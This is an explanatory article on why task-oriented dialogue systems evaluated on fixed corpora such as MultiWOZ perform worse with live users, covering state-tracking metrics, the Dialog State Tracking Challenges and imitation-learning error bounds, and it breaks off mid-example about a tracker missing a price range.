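# Why task-oriented dialogue systems trained on fixed corpora fail with live users and new response wording, and how interactive evaluation shows it

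## How task-oriented dialogue systems work and the two ways of testing them

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a user to complete a defined task, such as booking a table or finding a train, using a database or other tools. Unlike with an open-ended chatbot, one can check afterwards whether the task was completed. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, a 2026 review by Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, cites a 2022 survey in which 54% of companies already used such a system to communicate with their customers.

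Researchers test these systems in two ways. In corpus-based evaluation, they score a system on recorded dialogues, where the user's turns stay the same whatever the system replies. In interactive evaluation, the system holds new conversations with a person or a user simulator (a program that plays the user), who reacts to its replies. The two methods can give different results for the same system, mostly because of what the system receives as input at each turn and where that input comes from.

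### One restaurant request

Suppose a visitor to Cambridge has chosen a hotel in the centre and then types a request for a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area. *Robust Conversational AI with Grounded Text Generation* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes the classical design, in which four components process this message in sequence.

Language understanding comes first and extracts the user's intent (find a restaurant) and any slots in the message. A slot is a named piece of information the task needs, and each slot takes a value. Here, food = Australasian and price range = moderate. The area is harder to extract because its value is not in the message.

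The state tracker then updates the dialogue state, which is the set of slots and values recording what the user has asked for so far. It can add, change or delete slots. Here it adds food and price range, and it must also infer that the restaurant's area is the centre, which the user mentioned only when talking about the hotel. A slot the user has not mentioned holds "none", and a slot on which the user has no preference holds "don't care".

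The system searches the database using the state as its query and finds nothing. The dialogue policy is the rule or model that chooses what the system does next. It takes the conversation, the state and the empty search result and picks a dialogue act, which represents the meaning of an utterance apart from its wording. Here the act would be something like not-found(food = Australasian). If the area were still unknown, request(area) might be better.

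Response generation turns the act into a sentence. The simplest method uses a response template, a fixed sentence pattern with gaps for the values. Gao and colleagues describe a variant in which a language model smooths the templates' output, so 15 to 30 simple templates are enough for most tasks.

The visitor says British food is fine. The tracker overwrites the food slot and keeps the rest, and the search now returns some restaurants. The policy offers one, and the visitor asks for its phone number. A phone number is a *requestable* slot, which the user wants to find out. Food, area and price range are *informable* slots, which the user supplies to narrow the search. The metrics below measure the two separately.

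In this design, a mistake by one component carries through to the later ones. If the first component extracts "Austrian" where the user typed "Australasian", the user ends up with Austrian food even if every later component works perfectly. Researchers call this error propagation, and Teng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAinsTOD*, give it as the main reason for merging the components.

Some merged models go only part of the way. A word-level tracker takes the text of the conversation and produces the state directly, with no separate understanding step, and a word-level policy goes from the state straight to a sentence. An end-to-end model covers everything. In the version that Teng and colleagues formalise, one language model writes out the state, the program inserts the search result, and the model continues with the dialogue act and then the reply, all as a single sequence of text. If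 $C$ is the conversation so far, $B$ the state, $E$ the search result, $A$ the act and $R$ the reply, training raises the probability

$$p(B \mid C)\cdot p(A \mid C,B,E)\cdot p(R \mid C,B,E,A).$$

So the old steps remain as segments of the output. Gao and colleagues drop the act segment, arguing that labels for it are expensive to collect, but they keep the state. Because the state is still written out as text, a tester can score it separately or replace it with the correct one before the model continues.

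### MultiWOZ, the main fixed corpus

Most research on learned systems has used one collection of dialogues, which Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) presented in *MultiWOZ*. It contains 10,438 written dialogues between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre in Cambridge, covering seven domains (restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospital and police). Of these dialogues, 3,406 cover a single domain and 7,032 cover two to five.

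People played both the user and the system, a method called Wizard-of-Oz because a human stands in for the machine. The team drew each task at random from the slots and values in the database and turned it into written instructions for the worker who played the tourist. In one sample goal, the tourist wants a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, booked for three people and five nights from Monday. The tourist then wants a table at 18:30 at a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area, or a British one if there is none. The worker saw the goal a bit at a time. Some goals contained constraints that no database entry could satisfy, together with a fallback, so that users would change their minds partway.

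The worker who played the clerk, the "wizard", entered the tourist's requirements into a web form, which queried the database. The form's contents also served as the dialogue state label, which made labelling at this scale cheap. In total, 1,249 workers contributed. Several could work on one dialogue, each reading the history before adding to it, and the team found only a small share of the resulting dialogues incoherent.

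The labels come from busy clerks filling in a form, and they contain mistakes. Version 2.1 of the corpus changed 32% of the state labels, across 40% of turns, according to *DarwinTOD* (2026), and further corrected versions followed. The makeup of the test set also affects what a score can mean. Budzianowski and colleagues put only fully successful dialogues into the test set of about 1,000, so models are never tested on a conversation that failed. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) found that 174 of the 1,000 test goals also occur in the training or validation data, and that the test set contains no new slot-value pairs, so a model could in principle do well by memorising the database.

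### Scoring the state

Every recorded turn comes with a correct state, so a tracker is easy to score. *Slot accuracy* is the share of individual slots that the tracker gets right. *Joint goal accuracy* is the share of turns at which every slot in the predicted state is correct. *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADE, a tracker that generates slot values word by word and can copy them from the conversation. On the 30 slots of the five larger MultiWOZ domains, TRADE scored 96.92% for slot accuracy but 48.62% for joint goal accuracy.

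Nearly all of that gap is arithmetic. If each of 30 slots is right 96.92% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right at once is

$$0.9692^{30} \approx 0.39.$$

If its errors were independent, a tracker that is wrong about one slot in 32 would therefore get a perfect state on only 39% of turns. TRADE got a perfect state on almost 49%, so its errors cluster in some turns. It makes about 0.92 slot errors per turn on average, and 51% of turns contain at least one, so a turn with errors contains about 1.8. If the errors were independent, it would contain about 1.5.

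Errors are more common in long conversations. *Modeling Long Context for Task-Oriented Dialogue State Generation*, a follow-up from 2020, reports that about 27% of test cases have a history of more than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and that TRADE's joint accuracy on them fell below 22% in that experiment. If overall accuracy stayed near 49%, accuracy on the shorter cases must have been at least 58%. One reason, which Jacqmin, Rojas-Barahona and Favre (2022) point out in *Do you follow me?*, a survey of state tracking, is that the state accumulates, so a single wrong value can spoil every later turn of the same dialogue.

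The same survey criticizes slot accuracy for the opposite reason. Users leave most slots unmentioned at any given turn, and a tracker earns credit for each "none" it gets right. Researchers have proposed compromises, such as a score that ignores unmentioned slots and one that is more lenient about errors from an earlier turn, but joint goal accuracy remains the main metric. The best tracker that Jacqmin and colleagues list reached a joint goal accuracy of 61.02% on MultiWOZ 2.1, compared with 45.60% for TRADE.

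### Scoring the replies

There is no single correct reply, so the metrics for replies are less direct. The three standard ones on MultiWOZ all use text with placeholders instead of values. A model writes "RESTAURANT-NAME is in the AREA", and a later step fills in the values.

*BLEU*, a metric from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words the model's reply shares with the human clerk's reply. Translations can often be compared with several reference texts, but here there is only one, and a good reply to a tourist can take many forms. Nekvinda and Dušek say that BLEU is not an ideal measure of fluency.

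*Inform rate* and *success rate* measure task completion. Whenever a system reply contains a placeholder for a venue name or a train number, the scoring program queries the database with the dialogue state at that moment and takes an entry from the results as the system's offer. At the end of the dialogue, it compares the last offer in each domain with the user's goal. The inform rate is the share of dialogues in which the offers satisfy the goal in every domain. The success rate is the share in which the system also mentioned every requestable slot the user wanted, such as the phone number. Because the offer depends on the state, a model with a wrong state fails even if its sentences are flawless.

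Even the human clerks score below 100% on this measure. Nekvinda and Dušek obtained an inform rate of 93.7% and a success rate of 90.9% using the recorded replies and the labelled states as input. The first baseline model for the corpus, by Budzianowski and colleagues, scored about 71% and 61%. In the same paper, the team said they reported three metrics instead of one because evaluation without real users "can be misleading".

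### A corpus-based test, step by step

In a test on a recorded dialogue of eight exchanges, the model first receives the tourist's opening message and produces a state, a reply, or both. The testing program stores this output for scoring. At the second exchange, the model receives the tourist's first message, the clerk's recorded reply and the tourist's second message, but not its own first reply. The test continues this way to the end of the recording, and then the program calculates the metrics.

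So the model starts every turn from a conversation that a competent human clerk has conducted up to that point. The tourist's next message was a reply to the clerk, so it may not fit what the model just wrote, a clash known as policy mismatch. Nekvinda and Dušek also note that a system must in practice name the venue at the one suitable turn, because by the next turn the recorded conversation has moved on.

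How much more help the model gets depends on the kind of model:

| Input at each turn | State tracker | Policy-only model | End-to-end model | Any system, interactive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier user turns | recorded | recorded | recorded | new, in reaction to the system |
| Earlier system replies | the clerk's | the clerk's | the clerk's | the system's own |
| Current dialogue state | own prediction | correct state from the labels | own prediction | own prediction |

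Policy-only models learn to choose and word replies but have no tracker, so they get the correct dialogue state in both training and testing. The 2018 baseline worked this way too, to measure reply generation without interference from tracking errors. Correct answers can also leak into the test where a reader would not expect them. Some scoring scripts take the current domain from the labels. Others use the labels to determine whether a booking succeeded, because the database has no record of free tables.

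Nekvinda and Dušek ran 13 published systems through a single scoring script to see how much this matters. UBAR, an end-to-end model whose original evaluation had used some ground-truth data, fell from a reported success rate of 81.8% to 70.3%. DAMD, another end-to-end model, fell from 60.4% to 47.6%. Under a lenient setting, which among other things took the domain from the labels and ignored the user's other constraints once a venue name was present, DAMD scored 63.0%. They conclude that the lenient setting hides a problem with the model's tracking.

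### An interactive test, step by step

An interactive test starts from a user goal, the set of constraints and requests that the user is to pursue, and has no recorded dialogue to follow. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a typical procedure in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, using a fixed list of 1,000 goals modelled on MultiWOZ. They sampled slots according to how often each occurs in the corpus, removed odd combinations (such as both stating a train's arrival time and asking for it), and redrew any goal that no database entry could meet. Of the resulting goals, 328 cover one domain, 549 cover two and 123 cover three.

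The user, human or simulated, starts by stating part of the goal. The system tracks the state, searches, chooses an act and replies, always working from its own earlier output. The user then responds by answering a question, repeating a request the system did not address, or changing a constraint when told that nothing is available. In this study, the simulator was a program that followed hand-written rules to work through its goal. The exchange continues until the user is finished or the dialogue reaches 20 turns, where one turn is a user message plus the system's answer. A dialogue over the limit counts as a failure.

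At the end, the dialogue counts as a success only if the system answered every request for information and the item it offered meets every constraint in the goal. The success rate in the corpus test is similar in spirit, but Takanobu and colleagues warn that it is a different quantity, because it is computed on single turns rather than over a whole dialogue. The term "inform" also changes meaning between the two tests. In the corpus metrics it refers to whether the offered item fits the goal, while in their interactive evaluation it refers to whether the system answered the requests, and the fit of the item is called "match rate". Inform scores from different papers may therefore measure different things.

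A corpus-based test needs no users and costs little to run, and the same recordings can be used to test every version of every system. Braggaar and colleagues list the advantages of automatic metrics in general as speed, low cost, repeatability and, often, a precise definition. In an interactive test, the user responds to what the system does. If the system asks an unnecessary question, the user has to answer it; if it misunderstands, the user may correct it or become confused too, and either way the outcome affects the score. But an interactive test requires either people, who must be recruited and paid, or a simulator, which reflects its designer's assumptions about how people behave.

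### What researchers use now

Of the 13 MultiWOZ systems that Nekvinda and Dušek examined in 2021, seven had only BLEU, inform and success scores. For four others, the developers had also asked people to rate individual replies. Only two had been evaluated by people on full dialogues. One obstacle was that a person cannot hold a conversation with a system that answers in placeholders, and only four of the 12 systems with available source code included a script to fill them in.

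The review by Braggaar and colleagues gives a wider and rather different view. Across 122 papers, they counted 109 qualities that researchers tried to measure, most often user satisfaction. Surveys or ratings were by far the most common method, used in 81 papers, and the review describes human evaluation as generally still the gold standard. However, two choices skew these counts. The systematic search ended in December 2021, and it excluded papers whose only metrics were BLEU or F-scores (a measure that combines precision and recall). That exclusion left out much of the research that relies on recorded dialogues alone. The review discusses later work less formally, and describes two new uses of language models, scoring dialogues and simulating users.

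The newest benchmarks are interactive. In τ²-Bench, a customer-service test that *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) uses as its main domain, a system talks with a user and operates tools, and a program scores it. According to *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), task-oriented benchmarks usually check the state of the database, a method that is precise but limited to closed domains. This check compares the final records with what they should contain and does not score the wording of the replies.

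Fixed corpora are still heavily used. Teng and colleagues trained their 2026 system on 11 public datasets with about 471,000 turns in total, and reported its end-to-end results on three recorded corpora, including MultiWOZ. *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026) says that MultiWOZ "continues to underpin much of the progress" in state tracking.

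## 2013 to 2014: tracking challenges that tested on unfamiliar dialogue systems

Researchers knew before MultiWOZ that a state tracker's results on recorded dialogues could be misleading. In *A belief tracking challenge task for spoken dialog systems* (2012), Jason Williams of Microsoft Research cited a telephone system that had taken calls from the public. Its tracker kept a probability for each possible state instead of choosing one, a technique that had improved systems in the laboratory. With real callers, the technique sometimes made the system worse, because live calls differed from the model in ways that are hard to anticipate during training.

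Williams proposed a public contest on recorded calls, which became the Dialog State Tracking Challenge. In its first three rounds, in 2013 and 2014, the organisers deliberately tested trackers on dialogue systems or tasks that differed from those in the training data.

### How a new tracker changes its own input

The organisers explained their reasoning in slides from December 2012 and again in the report on the first round, *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge* by Williams, Raux and colleagues (2013). A team trains a tracker on calls that an older system handled, then installs it in a live system. That system uses the tracker's estimate to choose its next action, so a different estimate changes what the system asks and what the caller says in reply. If the new tracker gives bus routes lower confidence scores than the old one did, the system will ask more callers to confirm their route, and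 the tracker will have to interpret far more "yes" and "no" answers than it was trained on.

So a developer knows in advance that live data will differ from the training data, but not how or by how much. Williams and colleagues concluded that the usual machine learning practice of drawing training and test data from the same distribution "may overstate performance" here. Later research formally analyzed this kind of shift, which the system itself causes.

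The challenge organizers used a fixed corpus anyway, partly because many research groups could not afford to build a complete speech system. To imitate deployment, they took the test calls from different systems than the training calls. This imitated deployment only partly, because each competing tracker ran on finished calls. Another tracker had already shaped those conversations, and the competing tracker's output never influenced what the system asked next.

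### Fifteen thousand calls about buses

The first challenge used more than 15,000 calls from Pittsburgh bus riders seeking timetable information, recorded over almost three years. Three research groups had built the systems that answered them. Groups A and C let callers give any detail at any time, while Group B's system asked for one item at a time and could recognise only that item.

Speech recognition was poor, with word error rates between 48% and 62% on the test calls. The recogniser therefore produced a ranked list of guesses, and the understanding component turned these into slot values with confidence scores. A tracker had to assign a probability to every value that had come up so far in the call, and to the possibility that none of them was right. The nine slots included the route, the date, the time and several descriptions of the origin and destination.

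Nine teams entered 27 trackers, and the organisers compared them with two very simple baselines. One always answered that none of the values was right. The other used a rule common in commercial systems and kept the value with the highest confidence score so far. The table gives the share of trackers that were more accurate than both baselines on turns with new information about a slot.

| Test set | Test calls | System that took the calls | Training calls from the same group | Trackers that beat both baselines |
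|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST1 | 715 | Group A, very similar to the training systems | 12,275 (1,656 with labels) | 75% |
| TEST2 | 750 | Group A, with a different dialogue controller | 12,275 (1,656 with labels) | 89% |
| TEST3 | 1,020 | Group B, very similar to the training system | 688 | 48% |
| TEST4 | 438 | Group C, entirely different | none | 38% |

These figures do not decline steadily from familiar to unfamiliar systems, since more trackers beat the baselines on TEST2 than on TEST1. TEST2 kept the recogniser and the understanding component of the training systems but changed the controller, which decides what to say next. Of the four sets, it comes closest to the organisers' argument about deployment. The sharp drop came where matched training data was scarce or absent. On TEST3 the system was familiar, but the teams had only 688 calls to learn from.

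The share of trackers that beat a baseline also depends on how good the baseline is. Group A's confidence scores separated right values from wrong ones poorly, which weakened the baseline rule that relied on them, whereas TEST3's scores were the most informative of the four sets. Williams and colleagues found that trackers on the Group A sets almost never preferred a lower-ranked guess to the top one, and they attribute the large gains there mainly to the weak confidence scores. So part of the difference between 89% and 48% comes from the stronger baseline on TEST3.

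The changed controller cannot easily account for the whole fall to 48%. On the Group B training calls, which came from a very similar system, 82% of trackers had beaten both baselines. But the trackers had learned from those calls, so the fall looks like ordinary overfitting to a small sample. Group A's trackers also had a much smaller margin over the baselines on both test sets than on the training data. The changed controller may have hurt performance somewhat, but these results do not isolate its effect.

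*A simple and generic belief tracking mechanism for the dialog state tracking challenge* (Wang and Lemon, 2013) presented a tracker that required no training and used a few rules of probability that applied to any domain. Its accuracy was comparable to that of the machine-learning entries, another sign that the learned trackers were gaining little from their data.

### Training on every system at once

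A developer who cannot predict the mismatch can train on as many kinds of conversation as possible. Williams tested this approach on the same bus calls in *Multi-domain learning and generalization in dialog state tracking* (2013). The tracker was a linear model that scored each candidate value using features such as its confidence score, the number of times the system had requested the slot, and whether the caller had said "yes" to a confirmation. These features can be interpreted in much the same way for a bus route as for a date, and across systems, so data about one slot might help with the rest.

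Williams compared separate models for each slot and system with three ways of sharing data. The simplest put everything into one pool and added a label for the origin of each example. A more refined method, which Hal Daumé III had developed, copies the features. With three sources of data, an example with features $X$ from the first or the second source becomes

$$\langle X, 0, 0, X\rangle \quad\text{or}\quad \langle 0, X, 0, X\rangle.$$

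The last block is common to all sources, and each of the others is private to one source. Training penalises every non-zero weight, so a pattern that holds in every source incurs the smallest penalty when it is stored once, in the common block. The model uses a private block only where a feature behaves differently in one source. The third method was a compact version of this, with one model per source and all the other sources merged into a single second source.

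When Williams trained on half of the training calls and tested on the other half, sharing made little difference, sometimes helping and sometimes hurting. Pooling the slots gave the best result on Group B's calls and the worst on Group A's. On the real test sets, plain pooling did much better than every other method on TEST3 and TEST4. Most of the gain came from pooling slots, and a little came from pooling systems. Williams suggests that a pooled model has the most data for each weight it learns, so it fits the peculiarities of its training calls less closely. This slightly hurts performance in familiar conditions but improves it in unfamiliar ones.

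Williams describes TEST3 and TEST4 as highly mismatched, but a table in the same paper lists the mismatch of TEST3 as low. The low rating fits the description of the systems better, which suggests that pooling helped on TEST3 by making up for a shortage of data. Williams advised developers to pool all their data, because they cannot know beforehand how much a new tracker will change the conversations.

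A researcher who had run only the matched experiment would have found no reason to pool the data, even though pooling was the choice that mattered most on the unfamiliar system.

### The second challenge: the same task with a new policy

In the second round, 184 paid callers looked for restaurants in Cambridge (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge*, 2014). The organisers made a new dialogue manager the main difference between the training and test data. They had three managers, each with a good and an artificially degraded speech recogniser. The two managers in the training data chose their actions by hand-written policies. The one in the test data used the same tracking method as one of those two, but it had learned its policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Williams, Henderson and colleagues write in *The Dialog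 State Tracking Challenge Series* (2014) that the organisers did this to simulate the mismatch between training and deployment and to penalise overfitting to known conditions.

Callers could now change their minds during a dialogue, and in about 40% of dialogues they altered at least one constraint. The organisers sometimes asked them to find a second restaurant, or gave them a request that the database could not satisfy. A tracker that keeps the most confident value does badly under these conditions, because it keeps "Chinese" until the recogniser gives "Italian" a higher confidence score. This baseline scored 61.9% for joint goal accuracy, while a second rule-based baseline, which let new evidence replace old, scored 71.9%.

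The best of the 31 entries scored 78.4%, and the better baseline scored 71.9%. Only 14 entries, from four of the nine teams, beat that baseline. A tracker that chose the correct value whenever the understanding component had suggested it at some point would have scored 85.0%, so the best entry was about halfway between the baseline and that score. A tracker could exceed 85.0% by also using the recogniser's text to find values that the understanding component had missed, and the winning entry did use that text.

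This round allows a more direct comparison of matched and mismatched conditions than the first. Besides the 1,612 training dialogues and 1,117 test dialogues, teams received 506 labelled development dialogues, which came from the same two dialogue managers as the training data but different callers. Henderson and colleagues took each team's best entry and calculated its improvement over the baseline on the development and test sets. In every case the development set overestimated the improvement on the test set, "sometimes drastically", although it was still a reasonable guide overall. They concluded that trackers have trouble generalising to an unseen dialogue manager.

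Raw accuracy, by contrast, was generally higher on the test set. The development calls were harder to recognise, with a word error rate of 31.9% compared with 28.7% for the test calls, which is why the organisers measured improvement over a baseline. Their explanation is plausible, but repeated tuning is another possible one. Teams could check their work against the development labels as often as they liked, which inflates a development score even if the test data comes from the same system. To separate the two causes, the organisers would have needed another set of unseen calls with one of the old dialogue managers.

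The last experiment in the same paper combined the entries using a model that learned how to weigh all the trackers' outputs, which raised accuracy to 79.8%. But the model learned from one half of the test set and was tested on the other, so its training and test conditions matched, and the organisers acknowledge that they would not match in practice.

### The third challenge: unseen slots and values

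In the third round, teams trained on the restaurant dialogues from the previous round, but the 2,275 test dialogues also covered pubs and coffee shops. According to *The Third Dialog State Tracking Challenge* by Henderson, Thomson and Williams (2014), four slots were new: a nearby landmark, and whether a place had a television, had internet access or allowed children. Some old slots also gained values, with the area slot going from five to fifteen. Teams saw only 11 labelled dialogues of the new kind, for debugging.

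The best tracker reached 64.6% and the best baseline 57.5%. Half of the 28 entries beat that baseline, one of them by a tenth of a percentage point. Three of the seven teams did worse, relative to the baseline, on the slots they had trained on than on the new ones. Henderson and colleagues suggest that these teams had tuned their models too closely to the familiar slots and used a general model for the others. Callers also changed their goals in only 16.5% of the test dialogues, compared with 41.1% of the training dialogues, so a tracker that had learned the rate from the restaurant callers in the training data would have overestimated it for the test data.

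### What a change of wording could not do

The systems differed in many ways, but the challenge barely tested trackers on new response wording, because the organisers converted every system's output into a common set of dialogue acts before releasing the bus calls. Group B's system opened each call by naming the service and inviting the caller to give a bus route, with 28X as an example, or to say they were unsure. This prompt became a greeting, request(route) and two acts that gave examples of possible answers. Group A's system asked "Where are you leaving from?" and Group C's asked "Where do you wanna leave from?", and both became requests for the origin.

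A tracker that used the acts as input could therefore be protected from changes in wording. The features that Williams published for the pooling experiments, for example, record whether the system requested or confirmed a slot, but not how it phrased the question. Trackers could also use the system's sentences, however, because the logs included them. Wording could also affect act-based trackers indirectly, since a prompt that suggests "28X" may affect what the caller says next. Still, a good result on TEST2 is evidence that a tracker can handle a changed controller, but little evidence that it can handle new response templates, which became a problem for later trackers that used the system's words as input.

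Trackers were already moving towards raw text for user input. In a 2016 review of the series, Williams, Raux and Henderson count the direct use of speech recognition results as one of the three main advances that the challenges supported.

### From accurate tracking to successful calls

None of the three rounds measured whether callers got what they wanted. The 2012 slides describe whole-dialogue measures such as task completion as what ultimately matters, but state that no corpus can supply them. Williams defended the corpus design that year, arguing that earlier work had already linked good tracking to better dialogues. The reports on all three rounds still call for future work to verify that link, and the second report adds that paid callers behave differently from people who need the information.

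Sungjin Lee made an early attempt to measure how tracking affects dialogue policy in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Dialog State Tracking and Predictive Metrics for Dialog Policy Optimization* (2014). Lee trained a policy on the output of each tracker from the first challenge, using reinforcement learning from conversations conducted by another policy. Better tracking led to better policies, but the method relied on recorded calls, so the callers could not react to the new policies.

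Kim, Henderson and colleagues (2014), in *The use of discriminative belief tracking in POMDP-based dialogue systems*, put a neural tracker from the second challenge into a complete system at Cambridge. In conversations with a simulated user, the system performed better with this tracker than with its previous one. The tracker's estimates influenced the system's questions and the user's answers, creating feedback that the challenges could only imitate. But the experiment compared a leading tracker with an older design, which is an easier test than whether the challenge's ranking of closely matched entries would hold in live use.

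## 2010 to 2018: how a system's own mistakes change the conversations it meets

The tracking challenges imitated deployment by taking test calls from a different system, but they could not measure how much worse a new system would perform in live use. Robotics researchers had the same problem. When a program learns to steer by copying a human driver, its own steering takes it into situations missing from its training data. In 2010 they worked out how much this can harm performance in the worst case. By 2018 dialogue researchers were using both the argument and the remedy that came with it.

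### Policy, wording and users

Let $s(h)$ be the score a model can expect on its next turn after a conversation history $h$, such as the probability that a tracker gets the whole state right. The history depends on the dialogue policy $\pi$ that chose the system's acts, the wording $w$ that turned the acts into sentences, and the users $u$. A corpus-based test averages the score over histories from the recorded versions of all three (subscript $r$), and live use averages it over histories from the deployed versions (subscript $d$):

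$$S_{\text{corpus}}=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim(\pi_r,w_r,u_r)}[s(h)],\qquad S_{\text{live}}=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim(\pi_d,w_d,u_d)}[s(h)].$$

If $S(\pi,w,u)$ stands for any such average, changing one ingredient at a time splits the difference into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}S_{\text{live}}-S_{\text{corpus}}={}&\underbrace{S(\pi_d,w_r,u_r)-S(\pi_r,w_r,u_r)}_{\text{policy shift}}\\&+\underbrace{S(\pi_d,w_d,u_r)-S(\pi_d,w_r,u_r)}_{\text{wording shift}}\\&+\underbrace{S(\pi_d,w_d,u_d)-S(\pi_d,w_d,u_r)}_{\text{user shift}}.\end{aligned}$$

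Here $u$ means how people respond to any given conversation, not the particular words they typed. So if a policy gets more "yes" answers because it asks for more confirmations, that counts as policy shift. User shift occurs when different people would respond differently to the same conversation, as might a paid worker with a written goal and a customer planning a real trip.

The loss attributed to each change depends on which change is made first. Suppose a tracker scores 80% on the corpus, 76% if only the policy changes, 77% if only the wording changes, and 68% if both change. If the policy changes first, policy shift accounts for 4 points of the loss and wording shift for 8. If the wording changes first, wording shift accounts for 3 points and policy shift for 9. The order could matter in this way if the tracker misreads the new wording of confirmation questions, which the old policy hardly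 ever asked and the new one asks constantly. The total loss is 12 points in either order, but wording shift accounts for most of it only when the policy changes first.

Averaging over all six possible orders requires scores for mixtures such as the new policy with the old users. For MultiWOZ, nobody can bring back the original workers to collect those conversations. Experimenters instead change whichever ingredient they can and hold the others as constant as possible.

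### The cost of a first mistake

Imitation learning means training a model to copy an expert's recorded decisions, such as training a dialogue policy on the turns of human clerks. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the learned policy influences the inputs on which it will later be tested. The organisers of the tracking challenges would later describe the same problem for trackers.

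Their main result concerns a policy that makes decisions over $T$ steps. Let $\epsilon$ be its average error rate per step in situations that the expert reached, which is roughly what a corpus-based test measures. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Then the learned policy $\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

Until its first mistake, the policy is in familiar situations, where its error rate is $\epsilon$, so the chance that it makes a mistake within $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. After the mistake, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, and the training data gives no guarantee about what it does there. In the worst case, it incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$.

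Now take a dialogue of 10 turns in which the system has a 5% chance of a first error at each turn. If each error stays isolated, one expects $10\times0.05=0.5$ wrong turns. If instead every turn from the first error onwards is wrong, turn $t$ is right only when the system has made no error so far, and the expected number of wrong turns is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}\left(1-0.95^t\right)\approx 2.4.$$

| | 10 turns | 20 turns |
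|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong turns if errors stay isolated | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Expected wrong turns if every turn after the first error is wrong too | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Worst-case bound, $T^2\epsilon$ | 5 | 20 |
| Chance of a dialogue with no error at all | 60% | 36% |

Both systems would score 95% on a corpus-based test, because the test restarts each turn from the clerk's history. With live users, the first system would still get 95% of its turns right, but the second would get only 76%. Both have the same chance of an error-free dialogue, so counting only perfect dialogues would not show the difference either.

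The $T^2\epsilon$ figure is an upper limit, and for 20 turns it allows every turn to be wrong. It exceeds 2.4 in the 10-turn case because $\epsilon$ is only an average over the turns. If the 5% average came entirely from mistakes on the first turn, the system would fail there half the time and then get all 10 turns wrong, which gives an average of exactly 5 wrong turns. Some problems reach the limit, but the theorem does not show that dialogue is one of them. In a less extreme example by Matti Kääriäinen from 2006, a model predicts a sequence from its own previous output. Its expected number of mistakes follows the formula for a chain in which a second error can accidentally cancel the first, which gives about 2.1 for 10 steps and a 5% error rate.

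### Training on the model's own histories

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). The first round is ordinary imitation. In each later round, the trained policy acts, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The trainer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and retrains the policy. At the end, the trainer keeps the policy that does best on validation data. The expert can also take some of the decisions in early rounds, so that a bad first policy does not fill the dataset with useless situations.

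After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy on the situations that the successive policies reached, and $O(1)$ is a constant. The quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can repair any mistake within a few turns, $u$ stays small and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. A clerk can repair a search with the wrong price range by asking one question. If a mistake spoils the rest of the dialogue whatever anyone does, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

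The theorem also assumes that an expert is available to label every new situation, and that the learning method, over many rounds, does nearly as well as the best fixed policy would have done. Training a neural network does not guarantee that performance. The two error rates are also not comparable, because $\epsilon_N$ includes the awkward situations that follow mistakes. It may well be higher than $\epsilon$, so the linear bound is not necessarily lower in a short dialogue.

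In a racing game, Ross and colleagues found that extra laps by a human driver did not improve a controller trained to copy them, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the copying controller often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The gain was much smaller for reading handwritten words letter by letter, where only the previous letter came from the model's own output. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy per character, and DAgger gave 85.5%.

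Later theory weakened the case that the loss must grow with the square of dialogue length. The older analysis bounds the error per step and then multiplies it by the dialogue length $H$ twice. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead bounds the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence. Under certain conditions, this chance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ whatever the length, where $n$ is the number of expert demonstrations. A departure adds at most $H$ to the loss, so for a fixed $n$ the loss grows only linearly with $H$. In that setting, no interactive method such as DAgger can do better in general.

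The conditions are that training minimises the logarithmic loss (the standard loss for language models), one set of parameters serves all steps, the model can represent the expert exactly, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Dialogue models usually meet the first two. Human clerks do not meet the last one, since two clerks will answer the same request differently. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, even for interactive methods. They also note that practical problems, such as a model that cannot represent the expert, may still make interaction worthwhile. So theory alone does not settle how fast errors grow in dialogue.

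### A missed price range

Many state trackers use their own previous output as input. *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) presents one called SOM-DST, which reads the last two turns and the previous state. For each slot, it keeps the value, deletes it, sets it to "don't care" or writes a new one. This is efficient because, on average, only about one slot per turn needs a new value. During training, the previous state is always the correct label, but in use it is the tracker's own prediction.

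Suppose a visitor asks for a moderately priced British restaurant in the centre, and such a tracker records the food and the area but misses the price range. The system then searches all prices and offers an expensive restaurant. The visitor replies, "That's a bit much for us, have you anything like I said?" A corpus of competent clerks contains few turns like this, because a clerk who has noted the price range does not offer an expensive restaurant. The reply also names no price, and the slot that should hold the earlier request is empty. If the tracker leaves it empty, as its training encourages when a turn mentions no value, the next search will be wrong too.

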